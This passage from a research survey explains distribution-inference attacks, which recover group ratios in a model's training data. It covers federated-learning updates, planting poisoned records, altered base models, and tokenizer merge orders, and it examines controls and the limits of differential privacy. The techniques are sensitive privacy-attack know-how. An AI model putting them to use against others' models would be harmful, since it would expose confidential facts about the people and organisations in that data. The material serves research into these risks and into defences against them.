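The choice of property probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. The CIFAR-10 models classify images into ten kinds of animal or vehicle, and the property was the share of animals, which follows from the shares of the ten labels. A model trained on fewer animals will tend to predict animal labels less often. The CelebA property was arched eyebrows, which the models did not predict. Liu and colleagues also tested each attack on only 100 models, so an accuracy near 50% or 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

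### Watching the training

So far, the observer has seen only a finished model. But several organisations can also train a model together without exchanging records. Hospitals using federated learning, for example, each calculate how their own X-rays would change the weights and send these changes to a central server, which combines them and returns an updated model. A participating hospital can compare successive versions of the model and subtract its own contribution. If there are only two hospitals, the remainder is the other's contribution.

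Melis and colleagues showed how to use such updates to infer whether a batch contains records with a certain trait. Training proceeds in batches, often of a few dozen records. The observer uses the current model and some records of their own to calculate the weight changes that batches with and without the trait would produce. They then train a classifier on these examples and apply it to the other participant's updates. Because the examples come from the joint model, the observer doesn't have to train shadow models, and training the classifier took less than a minute on average.

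With two participants training on photographs of faces, the classifier's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0. AUC here is the chance that the classifier ranks a batch with the trait above one without it. The traits, which included sunglasses and race, were almost uncorrelated with the models' tasks, such as predicting sex or detecting a smile. On written reviews of doctors, the updates also revealed the doctor's specialty almost perfectly, simply because they show which words the batch contained. A language model of this kind stores a list of numbers for each word and changes only the lists for words in the batch.

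These results are about batches, not ratios. In the face experiments, half of the other participant's batches contained only photographs with the trait, and the other half contained none. Real batches would usually be mixed, so an observer would need to estimate how much of each batch had the trait. Melis and colleagues did test mixed batches. When only half the photographs in a batch showed a given person, the classifier detected that person's presence with an AUC above 0.8 for three out of five people.

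Someone who watches the training can also tell when something enters the data, which a finished model would not normally show. In one experiment, Melis and colleagues included photographs of same-sex groups only in rounds 500 to 1,500 out of 2,500. The classifier's output rose during those rounds and fell afterward.

A participant can also influence what the joint model learns by training their own copy to recognise the trait as well as do the agreed task, then uploading the resulting updates. The joint model learns to separate records with the trait from records without it, which makes the trait easier to detect in the other participants' updates. The participant does this without breaking the rules of the protocol.

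The signal weakens as more participants join, because the observer sees only the sum of everyone else's updates. On images, the attack became less accurate beyond about a dozen participants, though on reviews it could still identify who wrote many of them with 30. The attack also gets harder when participants send updates less often, after training on their whole dataset. With more than two participants, the observer may be unable to tell whose data has the trait. But if the observer can isolate the updates from someone's phone, the dataset may be one person's health measurements. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* points out that a property of the dataset is then a fact about its owner.

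Duddu and colleagues used updates in another way, to rebuild some of the training photographs, which they added to the data for their shadow models. When rebuilt photographs made up three quarters of that data, the accuracy in telling a 50% share of one sex from a 90% share on CelebA rose from 63% to 88%. But an observer who can rebuild training photographs hardly needs shadow models, because counting the women in six rebuilt photographs would give the right answer 89% of the time, if the photographs are a random sample and clear enough to show a person's sex.

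### Pooling data behind encryption

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko studied a more cautious arrangement, in which two organisations, such as banks that want to detect money laundering, pool their records under a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the final model. Each can query the model but sees no training updates. One wants to learn, for instance, whether most of the other's customers are women.

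The curious organisation trains shadow models on its own records combined with a stand-in for the other party's, with one version of the stand-in for each candidate ratio. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko tested cases where either 33% or 67% of the other party's records had the attribute. The meta-classifier on outputs picked the right ratio between 61% and 98% of the time when the training data included the attribute, and between 59% and 96% when it didn't. Someone who saw a single record from the other party could guess the ratio correctly 67% of the time, so the weakest of these results show very little leakage. The strongest result was for inferring income in census data from a model that predicts education.

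In the census and health experiments, each party contributed 2,000 records, and 33% of the observer's records had the attribute. The attribute therefore appeared in either 33% or 50% of the pooled records, which halved the gap the observer had to detect. The attack did better when the observer contributed nothing. Pooling data is dangerous because it gives a possible competitor access to a model and exact knowledge of part of its training set, not because it makes the finished model leak more about the other party. A party that joins an existing group is more exposed, because the others can compare the model before and after it joins.

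Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko also added an artificial attribute to real records to control what it was correlated with. The attack's accuracy was at least 74% when the attribute was correlated with the label. It was close to chance when the attribute was correlated only with some of the inputs, except in a simple model with three inputs. This fits the earlier explanation that predictions reveal a ratio most clearly when the groups have different outcomes.

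### Planting records

An observer who can add records to the training data can create such a difference in outcomes. Suppose a model predicts whether people have high incomes and takes sex as an input, so it can learn a separate rule for women. Suppose also that half the women with a particular set of other details have high incomes. Without added records, the model predicts 50% for these women however many women are in the data, so the observer can't infer the proportion of women from that prediction.

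Now let the observer plant records of similar women, all with the label "high income". Let t be the share of women in the original data, q the original rate of high incomes among these women, and r the number of planted records divided by the number of original ones. If the planted women otherwise resemble the real ones, a well-fitted model predicts

p = (t·q + r) / (t + r)

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the prediction is 75% if women make up 5% of the original data and 62.5% if they make up 15%. The planted records have more influence on a small group than on a large one. The observer can solve for the share:

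t = r(1 − p) / (p − q)

To use this formula, an attacker needs to know q and the size of the original dataset. In practice, the attacker can instead use shadow models trained with the same planted records.

Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase (2022) introduced attacks that plant records in the training data in *Property Inference from Poisoning*. They proved that their attack succeeds against any learning method that generalises well enough. It was over 90% accurate on census data and company emails when about a tenth of the training data was planted. Suri and colleagues note that the attack weakened as the target models became more complex. The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2023) needed fewer planted records. On census data, it had a 34% higher success rate than the earlier attack and ran 56.5 times faster. Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues extended it to estimate a group's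 exact share of the data and, as *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* describes, to detect whether a group is present at all.

Duddu and colleagues explain the effect more generally. Planted records make models trained on different distributions behave more differently, and they add unusual cases, which models tend to memorise. But the observer must be able to add records to the training set. This is plausible for a model that learns from public submissions or from several companies' data, though less so for one that a hospital trains only on its own X-rays.

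### Preparing the base model

An observer can influence training without touching the training data by publishing a base model for others to adapt. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*. Before publishing the base model, the observer alters it so that some of its internal signals differ between records with and without a chosen property.

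A simple case shows why this works. During training, the change to a weight is proportional to the signal that passes through it. Suppose a signal is zero for every photograph without a certain person. The weights attached to it then keep their starting values unless that person appears in the new training data. An observer can later check whether those weights have changed.

The attacks reached AUC scores above 0.9, and the altered base models remained almost as good at their main task, so a developer would have little reason to suspect them. But these scores are for detecting whether any records with the property were present. To estimate a ratio, the observer would have to infer the number of such records from the size of the change, which also depends on the developer's training time and settings.

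## Controls that show whether the ratio itself was recovered

A meta-classifier that separates models trained on 38% women from models trained on 65% women may be detecting something other than the share of women. Researchers usually change that share by dropping records, which changes other features of the training data too. Suppose a pool of census records covers 1,000 women and 2,000 men, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men have high incomes. (These numbers are invented.) Keeping all the women and dropping men until the share is right gives these training sets:

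| Share of women | Records | Share with high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2,632 | 22.4% |
| 65% | 1,538 | 17.0% |

The two census sets differ in size, and a model's weights can reveal size. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* describes a classifier that correctly identified which of five set sizes, from 1 to 1,000 images, had been used for 91.9% of fine-tuned image generators. Smaller sets left larger changes in the weights, probably because a model overfits a few images faster. The census sets also differ in their balance of labels, and Ramakrishna and Dán showed that an observer can infer this balance. If the trainer and the observer draw on the same pool, their data also overlaps. If each built a set with 38% women, the two sets would share about 89% of their records.

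### The census test, repeated

Suri and Evans first repeated Ganju and colleagues' two census tests under the original conditions and got nearly the same results. In that design, the trainer's and observer's records overlapped, and changing the ratio could also change the dataset's size and label balance. Suri and Evans then gave the trainer and observer separate records, drew random training sets, and kept the size and label balance the same at both ratios.

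| Candidate ratios | Original design | Stricter design, reading weights | Stricter design, threshold test | Accuracy from one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% or 65% women | 97% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 63.5% |
| 0% or 87% white people | 100% | 99.9% | 92.4% | 93.5% |

For the share of women, the accuracy fell below what a single record would allow. Suri and Evans conclude that the original attack was detecting other differences between the datasets. They changed several conditions together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 97% came from overlap, size or labels. It also doesn't show that the share of women can't be recovered from census models, because the later KL test detected differences in that share well in newer census data, again with separate records for each side.

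The test on race survived, but it was much easier. Three records from a training set are enough to tell, with 99.9% accuracy, whether it is 0% or 87% white. Race is also one of the model's inputs, so if nobody in the training set is white, the weights for the "white" input probably keep their starting values, like those in the altered base models. An attack could succeed by detecting these unchanged weights, which would reveal whether the group was present but not how large it was.

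### The botnet graphs

The experiment on botnet detectors isolates the effect of overlap. The detectors were trained on graphs of computer networks, with artificial botnets added to recorded internet traffic. The observer tried to tell whether a model's training graphs had an average clustering coefficient below 0.0061 or above 0.0071. When the observer and the model's trainer drew their graphs from the same pool, the meta-classifier was almost always right, even when trained on only ten models. When the pools were separate, it was right about 51% of the time.

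A likely explanation is that each graph in the pool has a fixed coefficient, so any training set with low coefficients has to draw on the same few graphs. The meta-classifier could then recognise models trained on those graphs without learning anything about clustering. The drop to 51% shows that this attack relied on the shared data. A better attack might still find the property, since even the simple loss test beat guessing when the pools were separate.

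### A checklist

These experiments, together with the problems in earlier ones, suggest six controls.

| Control | False result it excludes |
|---|---|
| The trainer and the observer use disjoint data | The attack recognises records that both sides used |
| Training sets have the same size at every ratio | The attack detects how much data a model had |
| Labels have the same balance at every ratio | The attack detects how common each label was |
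| Each model trains on a fresh random sample | The attack recognises one particular dataset per ratio |
| The test includes ratios that no shadow model had | The attack sorts models into familiar groups without learning how the ratio affects them |
| Researchers report the error of a blind guess | Estimates near 50% look accurate because most of the true ratios are near 50% |

Keeping the training sets the same size limits the ratios that researchers can test. If the data covers 1,000 women and 2,000 men, a set that is 90% women can have at most 1,111 records, so every other set has to shrink to match. Suri and Evans left out bone-age ratios below 20% and above 80% because the remaining X-rays were too few to train a useful model. However, the trainer and the observer don't need sets of the same size. In that experiment the trainer had 3,600 X-rays and the observer had 1,800, and the attack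 still worked well.

Equal label balance is harder to justify, because it can remove a real clue. In the example above, the share of people with high incomes is 0.3 − 0.2α, where α is the share of women. An observer who knows this formula and recovers a high-income share of 17% can conclude that 65% of the people were women. That conclusion would be wrong if the records came from a region with lower pay, so results from a test with unequal labels apply only to observers who can rule out such explanations. Researchers could report results with and without this control.

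The control can also create a new difference. To raise the share of high incomes in the second set from 17% to 22.4%, a researcher could drop people with low incomes. If the share of women stays at 65%, the rate of high incomes might rise from 10% to 14% among women and from 30% to 38% among men. A model trained on this set would predict higher incomes for both sexes, and an attack could detect that instead of the ratio. One remedy is to sample the same share of high incomes within each group, say 20%, before varying the ratio. This keeps the label balance and both groups' rates fixed, but it removes the link between sex and income found in the real population.

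Testing on new ratios, as Suri and Evans did, helps expose an attack that has learned only the peculiarities of each group of shadow models. An attack that learned these at 30% and 40% would not be expected to place a 35% model correctly. The other controls are still needed because, if the size of the training set rises steadily with the ratio, an attack that detects only size will also give sensible answers at 35%.

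### Guessing the design of the target model

Even in well-controlled experiments, researchers usually train shadow models with the same design and training settings as the target, which a real observer with only black-box access may not know. Suri and colleagues tested the effect of using different designs. The table gives the KL test's average accuracy in distinguishing 50% women from ten other ratios in the newer census data.

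| Target model | Shadow models: random forest | Linear | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

Suri and colleagues classify the neural networks as having high learning capacity and the other two designs as having low capacity. Accuracy averages 86.9% when the target and shadow models are in the same capacity class and 72.7% when they are in different classes.

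These averages combine very different results. Matching capacity makes almost no difference when the target is a random forest. Most of the lost accuracy comes from attacking a neural network with simpler shadow models, and linear ones are then less accurate than the 65% that a single record allows on average. An observer who knows nothing about the target could use three-layer networks, which were at least 80.8% accurate against every design, so not knowing the design is a small obstacle for this dataset and property.

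Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* that an observer can often work out the design beforehand by querying the model. They cite earlier attacks built for that purpose.

For images, the observer may also not know which feature extractor the trainer used, if any. The extractor in the bone-age models was DenseNet, an existing network. On the X-rays, the attack averaged 96.7% when the observer and trainer used the same extractor, and 91.2% when the trainer instead trained a whole network from scratch.

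Part of this drop comes from the classifiers rather than the extractor. The first average includes targets that use a support vector machine as the small classifier on top of the extractor, and these targets were unusually easy to attack (99.5% or more). Without them, the average is 93.8%. An observer who used support vector machines as shadow models reached 94.4% against the networks trained from scratch, so a good choice of shadow model almost eliminated the disadvantage.

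The loss was greater on CelebA. Accuracy at inferring the share of women from smile detectors fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the observer used an extractor and the trainer did not. The extractor was FaceNet, an existing face-recognition model, and using it lowered accuracy at detecting smiles from about 92% to about 82%. The attack may have been less accurate because the shadow models were worse at detecting smiles, rather than because they used an extractor. An observer with enough computing power could avoid the problem by training whole networks.

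### When the observer's data differs in other ways

An observer can try several model designs but may be unable to get suitable data. According to *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, the two candidate distributions typically differ only in how common one yes-or-no attribute is. In the experiments above, both sides' records also came from the same source. Newer attacks on language models still rely on this kind of control. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes observers who use the target's own fine-tuning procedure on data with chosen ratios.

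In the earlier X-ray example, 70% of boys and 30% of girls with certain bones were over 11. Suppose these rates hold in the observer's data, but the children at the target hospital are older, so the rates there are 80% and 40%. If 45% of the hospital's children are boys, its model predicts 0.58. The observer's shadow models give that prediction when 70% of the children are boys, so the observer overestimates the share of boys by 25 percentage points.

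Yang and colleagues raise the same problem with two banks. If Bank A trains shadow models on its own customers and uses them to infer a property of Bank B's data, differences between the customers can mislead the attack. Their answer is the Responsive CPI attack. (CPI stands for confidential property inference, their name for distribution inference.) It trains a new meta-classifier for each target and gives more weight to the shadow models that most resemble that target. The weight of shadow model i is

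rᵢ = N · K(dᵢ) / (K(d₁) + … + K(d_N)), where K(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here N is the number of shadow models, dᵢ is the distance between the parameters or outputs of shadow model i and those of the target, and σ controls how quickly a shadow model's influence falls with distance. With the main setting, σ² = 0.75, three shadow models at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 would get weights of about 1.78, 1.08 and 0.15, so the nearest would count about 12 times as much as the farthest.

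Yang and colleagues prove that the right weights correct for a mismatch if models like the target can occur among the shadow models, but they have to estimate those weights from a single target. They also assume that the same outputs indicate the same property in both populations, which is false in the X-ray example. There, the method would favour the wrong answer, because it would give the most weight to the shadow models trained on 70% boys, whose predictions best match the target's. Predictions for other X-rays might expose the mismatch, but the weighting can't correct it if all the shadow models were trained on the wrong population.

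Yang and colleagues used 45,211 telemarketing records from one Portuguese bank. They gave a random 25,000 to the trainer and the rest to the observer, and repeated the split 100 times. The observer had to decide whether more or less than 5% of the customers in the training data had defaulted. Random splits of one bank's records differ only by chance, so the results don't show how well an observer with another bank's data would do.

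Yang and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for shadow models. They train 100, make four altered copies of each training set, and estimate how each alteration would have changed the weights. This gives 500 models, but the extra 400 are closely related to the first 100. Some alterations change only whether a customer defaulted, so the altered records may not resemble those of real defaulters.

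The effect of a real mismatch is clearer in work on tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a language model. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, infer the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text. A common type of tokenizer repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and merges it, and the order of these merges is often public. Each merge therefore limits the possible mixes. Suppose pair A occurs 40 times per 1,000 pairs in English and 15 times in computer code, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 30 times in code. If the tokenizer merged A first, then A was at least as common as B:

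40α + 15(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 30(1 − α)

So at least a third of the text was English. Thousands of merges narrow the range, and the observer needs only sample text in each language, not shadow models.

Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages, mixed in random proportions. When the attack used other web pages as its sample text, its typical error in a language's share was about 0.015 percentage points. When it used Wikipedia articles, the error was about 1.7 points, more than 100 times as large. Random guesses missed by about 12 points, though guessing 10% for every language would have missed by only about 9. The attack remained useful because its original error was tiny, whereas most attacks on group ratios start with much larger errors.

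### What a test on a released model would need

A convincing test would use released models that other people had trained for their own purposes. Someone with a reliable record of each training set's composition would withhold it until the observer had committed to an estimate. The observer's data would come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital. The estimates would have to be closer to the truth than a guess based on everything publicly known about the developer but made without access to the model.

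Testing the attack on one model is not enough, because a single correct answer could be luck. If each model has one of two equally likely ratios, guessing would get ten out of ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. The test should also include models with similar group ratios but different dataset sizes, regions or label balances. If the estimates change with those features, the attack is not measuring the ratio. This check matters more for released models than for laboratory models, because nobody can hold the other features of a released model's training data equal.

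Nobody appears to have run such a test for a group ratio. In the experiments on ratios described above, the researchers trained the target models themselves. The tokenizer study comes closest, because Hayase and colleagues applied their method to tokenizers released with commercial language models. They estimated that 99.1% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was English, which fits OpenAI's description of a dataset filtered for English.

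Meta reported that about 82% of LLaMA's training data came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the data used to train its tokenizer was 11.3% web text and 23.1% books. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text than it used for the model. That may be true, but nobody can check the estimate without a reliable record of the tokenizer's own data.

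Models with public training data avoid this difficulty. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied OLMo and GPT-J, whose training text anyone can search. They measured how well a linear formula reproduces a model's step from one name to a related one, such as from John Lennon to the Beatles. The formula works better for kinds of facts whose names often appear together in the training text. A regression on these measurements predicted how often particular terms occurred, with low error even on a model and dataset it had not been fitted to. They could check the predictions against real counts, as a test of group ratios would require. But the predictions were counts of terms, not shares of a group, and two families of models would provide very few independent ratios to test.

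## How this differs from memorising individual records

A model memorises when it retains information specific to individual training records, such as one patient's unusual scan or a phone number in a piece of text. The table compares distribution inference with three attacks used to learn about a single record or person.

| Attack | What the observer guesses | What the observer needs | What success proves |
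|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution inference | A statistic of the training data, such as the share of women | Similar data in which they can vary that statistic | What kind of population the records came from |
| Membership inference | Whether one record was in the training data | The record itself, and usually similar data | The trainer used that record, or one that looks the same |
| Attribute inference | A hidden fact about one person | Other facts about the person, or a photograph | The fact is predictable, whether or not the person was in the training data |
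| Extraction | The content of training records | Access to the model, and a way to recognise a true copy | A text was in the training data, if it is too specific to arise by chance |

The methods for inferring group composition and for detecting individual records can be very similar. In LiRA, a membership attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the observer trains some shadow models with a given record and others without it, then checks which set the target model resembles. To estimate a group ratio, an observer does the same with shadow models trained on data with different ratios.

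Membership inference is the most common test of a model's privacy, according to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in the training data. If she knows only his age, job and postcode, a matching record could belong to someone else with the same details. She could rule this out if the training data covered the whole population, but then she would already know that Neil was in it. This objection applies mainly to tables with a few columns, because an X-ray or a long paragraph will rarely match two people.

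Membership matters most when it reveals something else about the person. If everyone in the training data has a certain disease, an observer who learns that Neil's record is included also learns that he has the disease. The observer can also use membership inference for attribute inference, by testing several versions of Neil's record, each with a different diagnosis, and picking the one that looks most like a training record.

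Attribute inference doesn't require memorisation. In Liu and colleagues' version, the observer gives the model a photograph and predicts a trait, such as the person's ethnicity, from the model's internal signals. These signals reflect how the network processes faces in general, so the attack should also work on people who were never in the training data.

A model can leak a ratio without leaking records, or leak a record while revealing little about the ratio. In an artificial example, a clinic has 3,200 patients and two "models" that ignore their input. Model A returns the number of women among the patients, with a small random error, typically one or two. This reveals the share of women to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the error hides whether any particular woman was a patient. Model B returns the full record of one patient picked at random. An observer who uses that record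 to decide whether 50% or 60% of the clinic's patients are women will be right only 55% of the time.

### Leakage over the course of training

Real models can leak in both ways, but not always at the same time. Suri and colleagues trained smile detectors on CelebA for longer than usual and attacked them after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. The KL test was already good at inferring the share of women after one epoch, although the models needed several to become good at detecting smiles. The leak grew with further training, then shrank significantly once the models overfitted, meaning they kept improving on their training records but not on new ones.

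Overfitting makes membership inference easier, because an overfitted model behaves differently on its training records than on other records. Suri and colleagues cite earlier work for this and don't report a membership attack on their smile detectors. They conclude that a trainer who overfits a model to hide the training set's group ratio risks exposing individual records.

The drop in distributional leakage may be partly an artefact of how the shadow models were trained. Suri and colleagues describe varying the training time of the target models. If the shadow models stopped training at the usual point, they would have resembled the targets less as the targets overfitted, and the attack could have failed for that reason. An observer who also overfitted the shadow models might recover some of the lost accuracy.

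Memorisation can also begin long before a model overfits. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* quotes earlier research finding that it "occurs early during training" and that stopping training early is not enough to prevent it. The researchers planted random sequences in the training data and tried to recover them. Random sequences are unusual and may be easier to detect than real text, so the results probably overstate the risk to ordinary records. Still, stopping early does not reliably prevent either leak.

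Suri and colleagues compared models trained with and without various protections and found that the more accurate models tended to leak more, with a correlation above 0.55 between task accuracy and n_leaked. This makes sense, since a model that has learned little about a population can leak little about it. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, and n_leaked is a poor measure of leakage. Accuracy also doesn't predict leakage across different tasks. The models that predicted a child's sex from an X-ray were often wrong, yet they leaked the age mix of their training data almost perfectly.

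### Why differential privacy limits one leak and not the other

Differential privacy is a guarantee about single records, and it limits how well membership inference can work. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any possible model M,

Pr(training on S gives M) ≤ e^ε · Pr(training on S′ gives M)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an observer has to decide whether the training set was S or S′, and both are equally likely beforehand. Seeing the trained model can raise the odds of either answer to at most e^ε to 1, so the observer is right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 53% for ε = 0.12.

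A change in the group ratio involves many records. To raise the share of women from 50% to 60% in a training set of 3,200, someone would have to replace 320 men's records with women's. Each replacement can multiply the probabilities by e^ε, so all of them together can multiply them by e^(320ε). For ε = 1, that is about 10¹³⁹, which rules out nothing. (Some versions of the guarantee cover adding or removing a record. A replacement then counts as two changes, and the exponent becomes 640ε.)

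The next table gives the highest accuracy that the guarantee allows for different numbers of replaced records.

| Records replaced, out of 3,200 | Change in the ratio | Ceiling, ε = 1 | Ceiling, ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 points | 73% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.1 points | 95% | 59% |
| 32 | 1 point | 100% | 98% |
| 320 | 10 points | 100% | 100% |

To lower the ceiling to 75% for a ten-point change, the trainer would need an ε of about 0.003. The same limit would then apply to every other pattern that depends on 320 records or fewer, so the model could learn little about those patterns.

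A ceiling of 100% means that the guarantee doesn't prevent a model from leaking its ratio, not that the model does leak it. Such a leak can be large. If Model A's random error follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4, the model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and still reveals the share of women almost exactly.

Suri and colleagues tested the effect on neural networks, using the newer census data and DP-SGD, a differentially private training method that limits how much each record can change the weights in a single step and adds random noise to the changes. The privacy guarantee can fail with a very small probability, here about five in a million. The attack figures are the KL test's average accuracy on the share of women.

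| Training of the target | Accuracy on the task | Attack with ordinary shadow models | Attack with shadow models trained like the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 77.9% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

Differential privacy seemed to weaken the attack mostly because the observer had trained the shadow models without it, so they did not match the target. When the observer trained them with the same ε as the target, the attack became more accurate than it had been without any protection. A real observer could often do the same because, as Suri and colleagues point out, organisations that release differentially private models often publish their ε.

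The stricter setting leaked more than the looser one in both columns. This may be because heavy noise limits a network to learning simple relations, so that it behaves more like a linear model. Linear models leaked the most in the earlier comparison on these data. Suri and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the experiment covers only one dataset and one property.

The n_leaked scores are less clear. With matched shadow models, the score was 4.2 without differential privacy, 2.9 at ε = 1.0 and 4.8 at ε = 0.12. The score fell at ε = 1.0 even though average accuracy rose. Each score is an average over ten ratios, and n_leaked rises steeply as accuracy nears 100%, so a few near-perfect results could have raised the score for the unprotected models. Either way, differential privacy did not come close to hiding the share of women.

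Ateniese and colleagues had already reported that differential privacy didn't stop their attack. But in their experiments the observer's data overlapped with the trainer's, which could have kept the attack accurate. Suri and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using separate data.

### Using one leak to sharpen the other

An observer who has recovered a group ratio can use it to improve membership inference. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images that resemble their training images. The basic membership attack looks for the generated image closest to a given photograph. If the target GAN produces a closer match than a GAN trained on other data, the photograph was probably in the target's training set.

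Zhou and colleagues made this test more lenient for people from the larger group. They added 2 · (2P − 1) to the maximum distance allowed for a match, where P is the share of training photographs that show people of the same sex as the person being tested. In a training set with 30% men, this adds 0.8 for a woman and subtracts 0.8 for a man. On CelebA, the attack's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5. The gain disappeared as the observer's estimate of the share of men approached 50%, where the adjustment is zero.

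The improvement reveals little about any individual. Suppose half of the photographs outside the training set show men. A woman's photograph is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely to occur in the training set as outside it, and a man's 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Ranking every woman above every man, without comparing any photograph with the GAN's images, would give an AUC of 0.60. The recovered ratio makes every woman's membership a little more likely, but the observer can't use it to identify which women were in the training set. If the outside photographs also showed 30% men, knowing the ratio wouldn't help at all.

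Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to classifiers. On CIFAR-10, knowing the ratio raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 63.1% to 66.9%. They also used the ratio to balance the data for training an attribute-inference attack, whose accuracy rose from 50.0% to 89.4%. The original attack did no better than guessing between two equally common answers, so the large gain may reflect its weakness more than the value of the ratio.

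Suri and colleagues tried the opposite and used membership inference to recover a ratio. The trainer had balanced the data by randomly dropping records from the larger group, and the observer wanted to know the original ratio. Suppose 70% of a hospital's X-rays were of girls. To reach 50%, the trainer keeps all the boys' X-rays and three sevenths of the girls'. An observer with 100 of the original X-rays for each sex and a perfect membership test would find that the trainer had used all 100 of the boys' X-rays and about 43 of the girls'. The original share of girls is then 100 / (100 + 43), or about 70%.

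Membership tests are too weak for this to work well. Suppose a test flags 7% of the records the trainer used and 5% of the others. Given 500 known X-rays for each sex, it would flag about 35 of the boys' and 29 of the girls'. The formula then gives 54% girls instead of 70%, and chance could easily change either count by five or six.

In the experiments, the observer had to tell whether the original ratio was 50% or something else. The method was right 57.1% of the time for the share of women in the census data, 50.0% for CelebA, and 65.9% for the age mix of the X-rays. In the X-ray experiment, the 500 known records were about 15% of the trainer's data. An observer with a random sample of 500 of the hospital's X-rays could estimate the original ratio fairly well without the model.

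### People who contribute many records

The discussion so far assumes one record per person. When someone contributes many, an observer can look for the distribution of that person's records instead of a particular record. Hartmann and colleagues call this distributional membership inference. Their example is a database of cancer patients that holds each person's weight and blood pressure on many days. An observer who wants to know whether an acquaintance has cancer doesn't know the exact readings, but can estimate their average and how much they vary. The observer then has to decide whether the training data came from everyone in a known group or from everyone except the acquaintance.

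Inferring whether a particular person's data was used in training can be framed as the same guessing game as distribution inference, but the observer learns a fact about one person. It works only if that person's data differs from everyone else's. If two patients have the same distribution of readings, the observer can't tell which of them took part.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the idea with artificial data from four parties, each contributing 512 records. The label depended on one input, and a second input was a noisy copy of the label. The noise was greatest for the fourth party, so adding its data made the second input a less reliable predictor of the label. In a linear fit, the weight on that input would be 0.40 without the fourth party's data and about 0.33 with it.

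The attacks detected the fourth party much better in networks that used both inputs than in networks that used only the first. Even with only the first input, they did better than guessing. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training set, which had 2,048 records with the fourth party and 1,536 without it. The attacks on networks that used both inputs could also have exploited this difference, so their success may not come entirely from the fourth party's unusual data.

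Hartmann and colleagues also describe independent work on subject membership inference, in which Suri and other co-authors study the same question in federated learning. In that setting, one person's records may be spread over several participants, as when a patient has visited more than one hospital.

A per-record privacy guarantee is also weak in these cases, because ε becomes 512ε for someone with 512 records. The trainer can protect all of a person's records together by increasing the noise in proportion to the largest number of records anyone contributed, but the trainer may not know that number, and the added noise makes the model less accurate.

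In the extreme case, a phone trains a model only on its owner's health measurements, and the property is the share of nights on which the owner slept less than five hours. Membership inference could show only that the phone used a particular night's record, whereas this share describes the owner's health.

The more people there are in a training set, the less each one affects the share of women. An observer who knows the sex of 19 out of 20 patients can work out the sex of the last one from the exact share, because each patient accounts for five percentage points. In a training set of 3,200 people, each accounts for 0.03 points. The attack's estimates for bone-age models were typically off by about three points, which exceeds one person's effect in any training set larger than about 33 people.

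### Rare groups and extracted text

The two leaks are also harder to tell apart when a group is very small. If three of the clinic's 3,200 patients have a rare disease, any trace of the disease in the model comes from those three records. A test for whether the group is present and a test for whether the three patients are members may then rely on the same memorised details. Differential privacy can protect the ratio in this case. With ε = 0.12, an observer could correctly tell a training set with these three records from one with three ordinary records in their place at most 59% of the time.

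An observer could also estimate a group's share of the training set by extracting records, for example by recovering passages of training text and counting how many were written by women. But these passages are not a random sample, because some records are easier to recover than others. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu and colleagues report that records from rare classes are more vulnerable to reconstruction.

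Let α be the true share of women, and suppose the observer is k times as likely to recover a text by a woman as one by a man. The expected share of women among the recovered texts is about

kα / (kα + 1 − α)

If women wrote 20% of the training text and their passages are three times as likely to be recovered as other passages (k = 3), they will account for about 43% of the recovered passages. Recovering more passages in the same way doesn't remove this error. To correct for it, the observer has to estimate k, for example by extracting text from shadow models with known training data. Using shadow models removes one of the main advantages of counting passages, which is that it otherwise doesn't require them.

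Duddu and colleagues argue that when training data has a longer tail, meaning more rare cases, models memorise more, and both membership inference and distribution inference become more effective. For distribution inference, they cite only *SNAP* and the paper by Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase. Both papers study records that the observer plants to expose the ratio, and rare cases that occur naturally may not have the same effect.

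Planting doesn't depend on memorisation either, since the proof by Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase requires only that the model generalises well. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is based on correlations, not causes, and none of their five experiments measures how tail length affects distribution inference.

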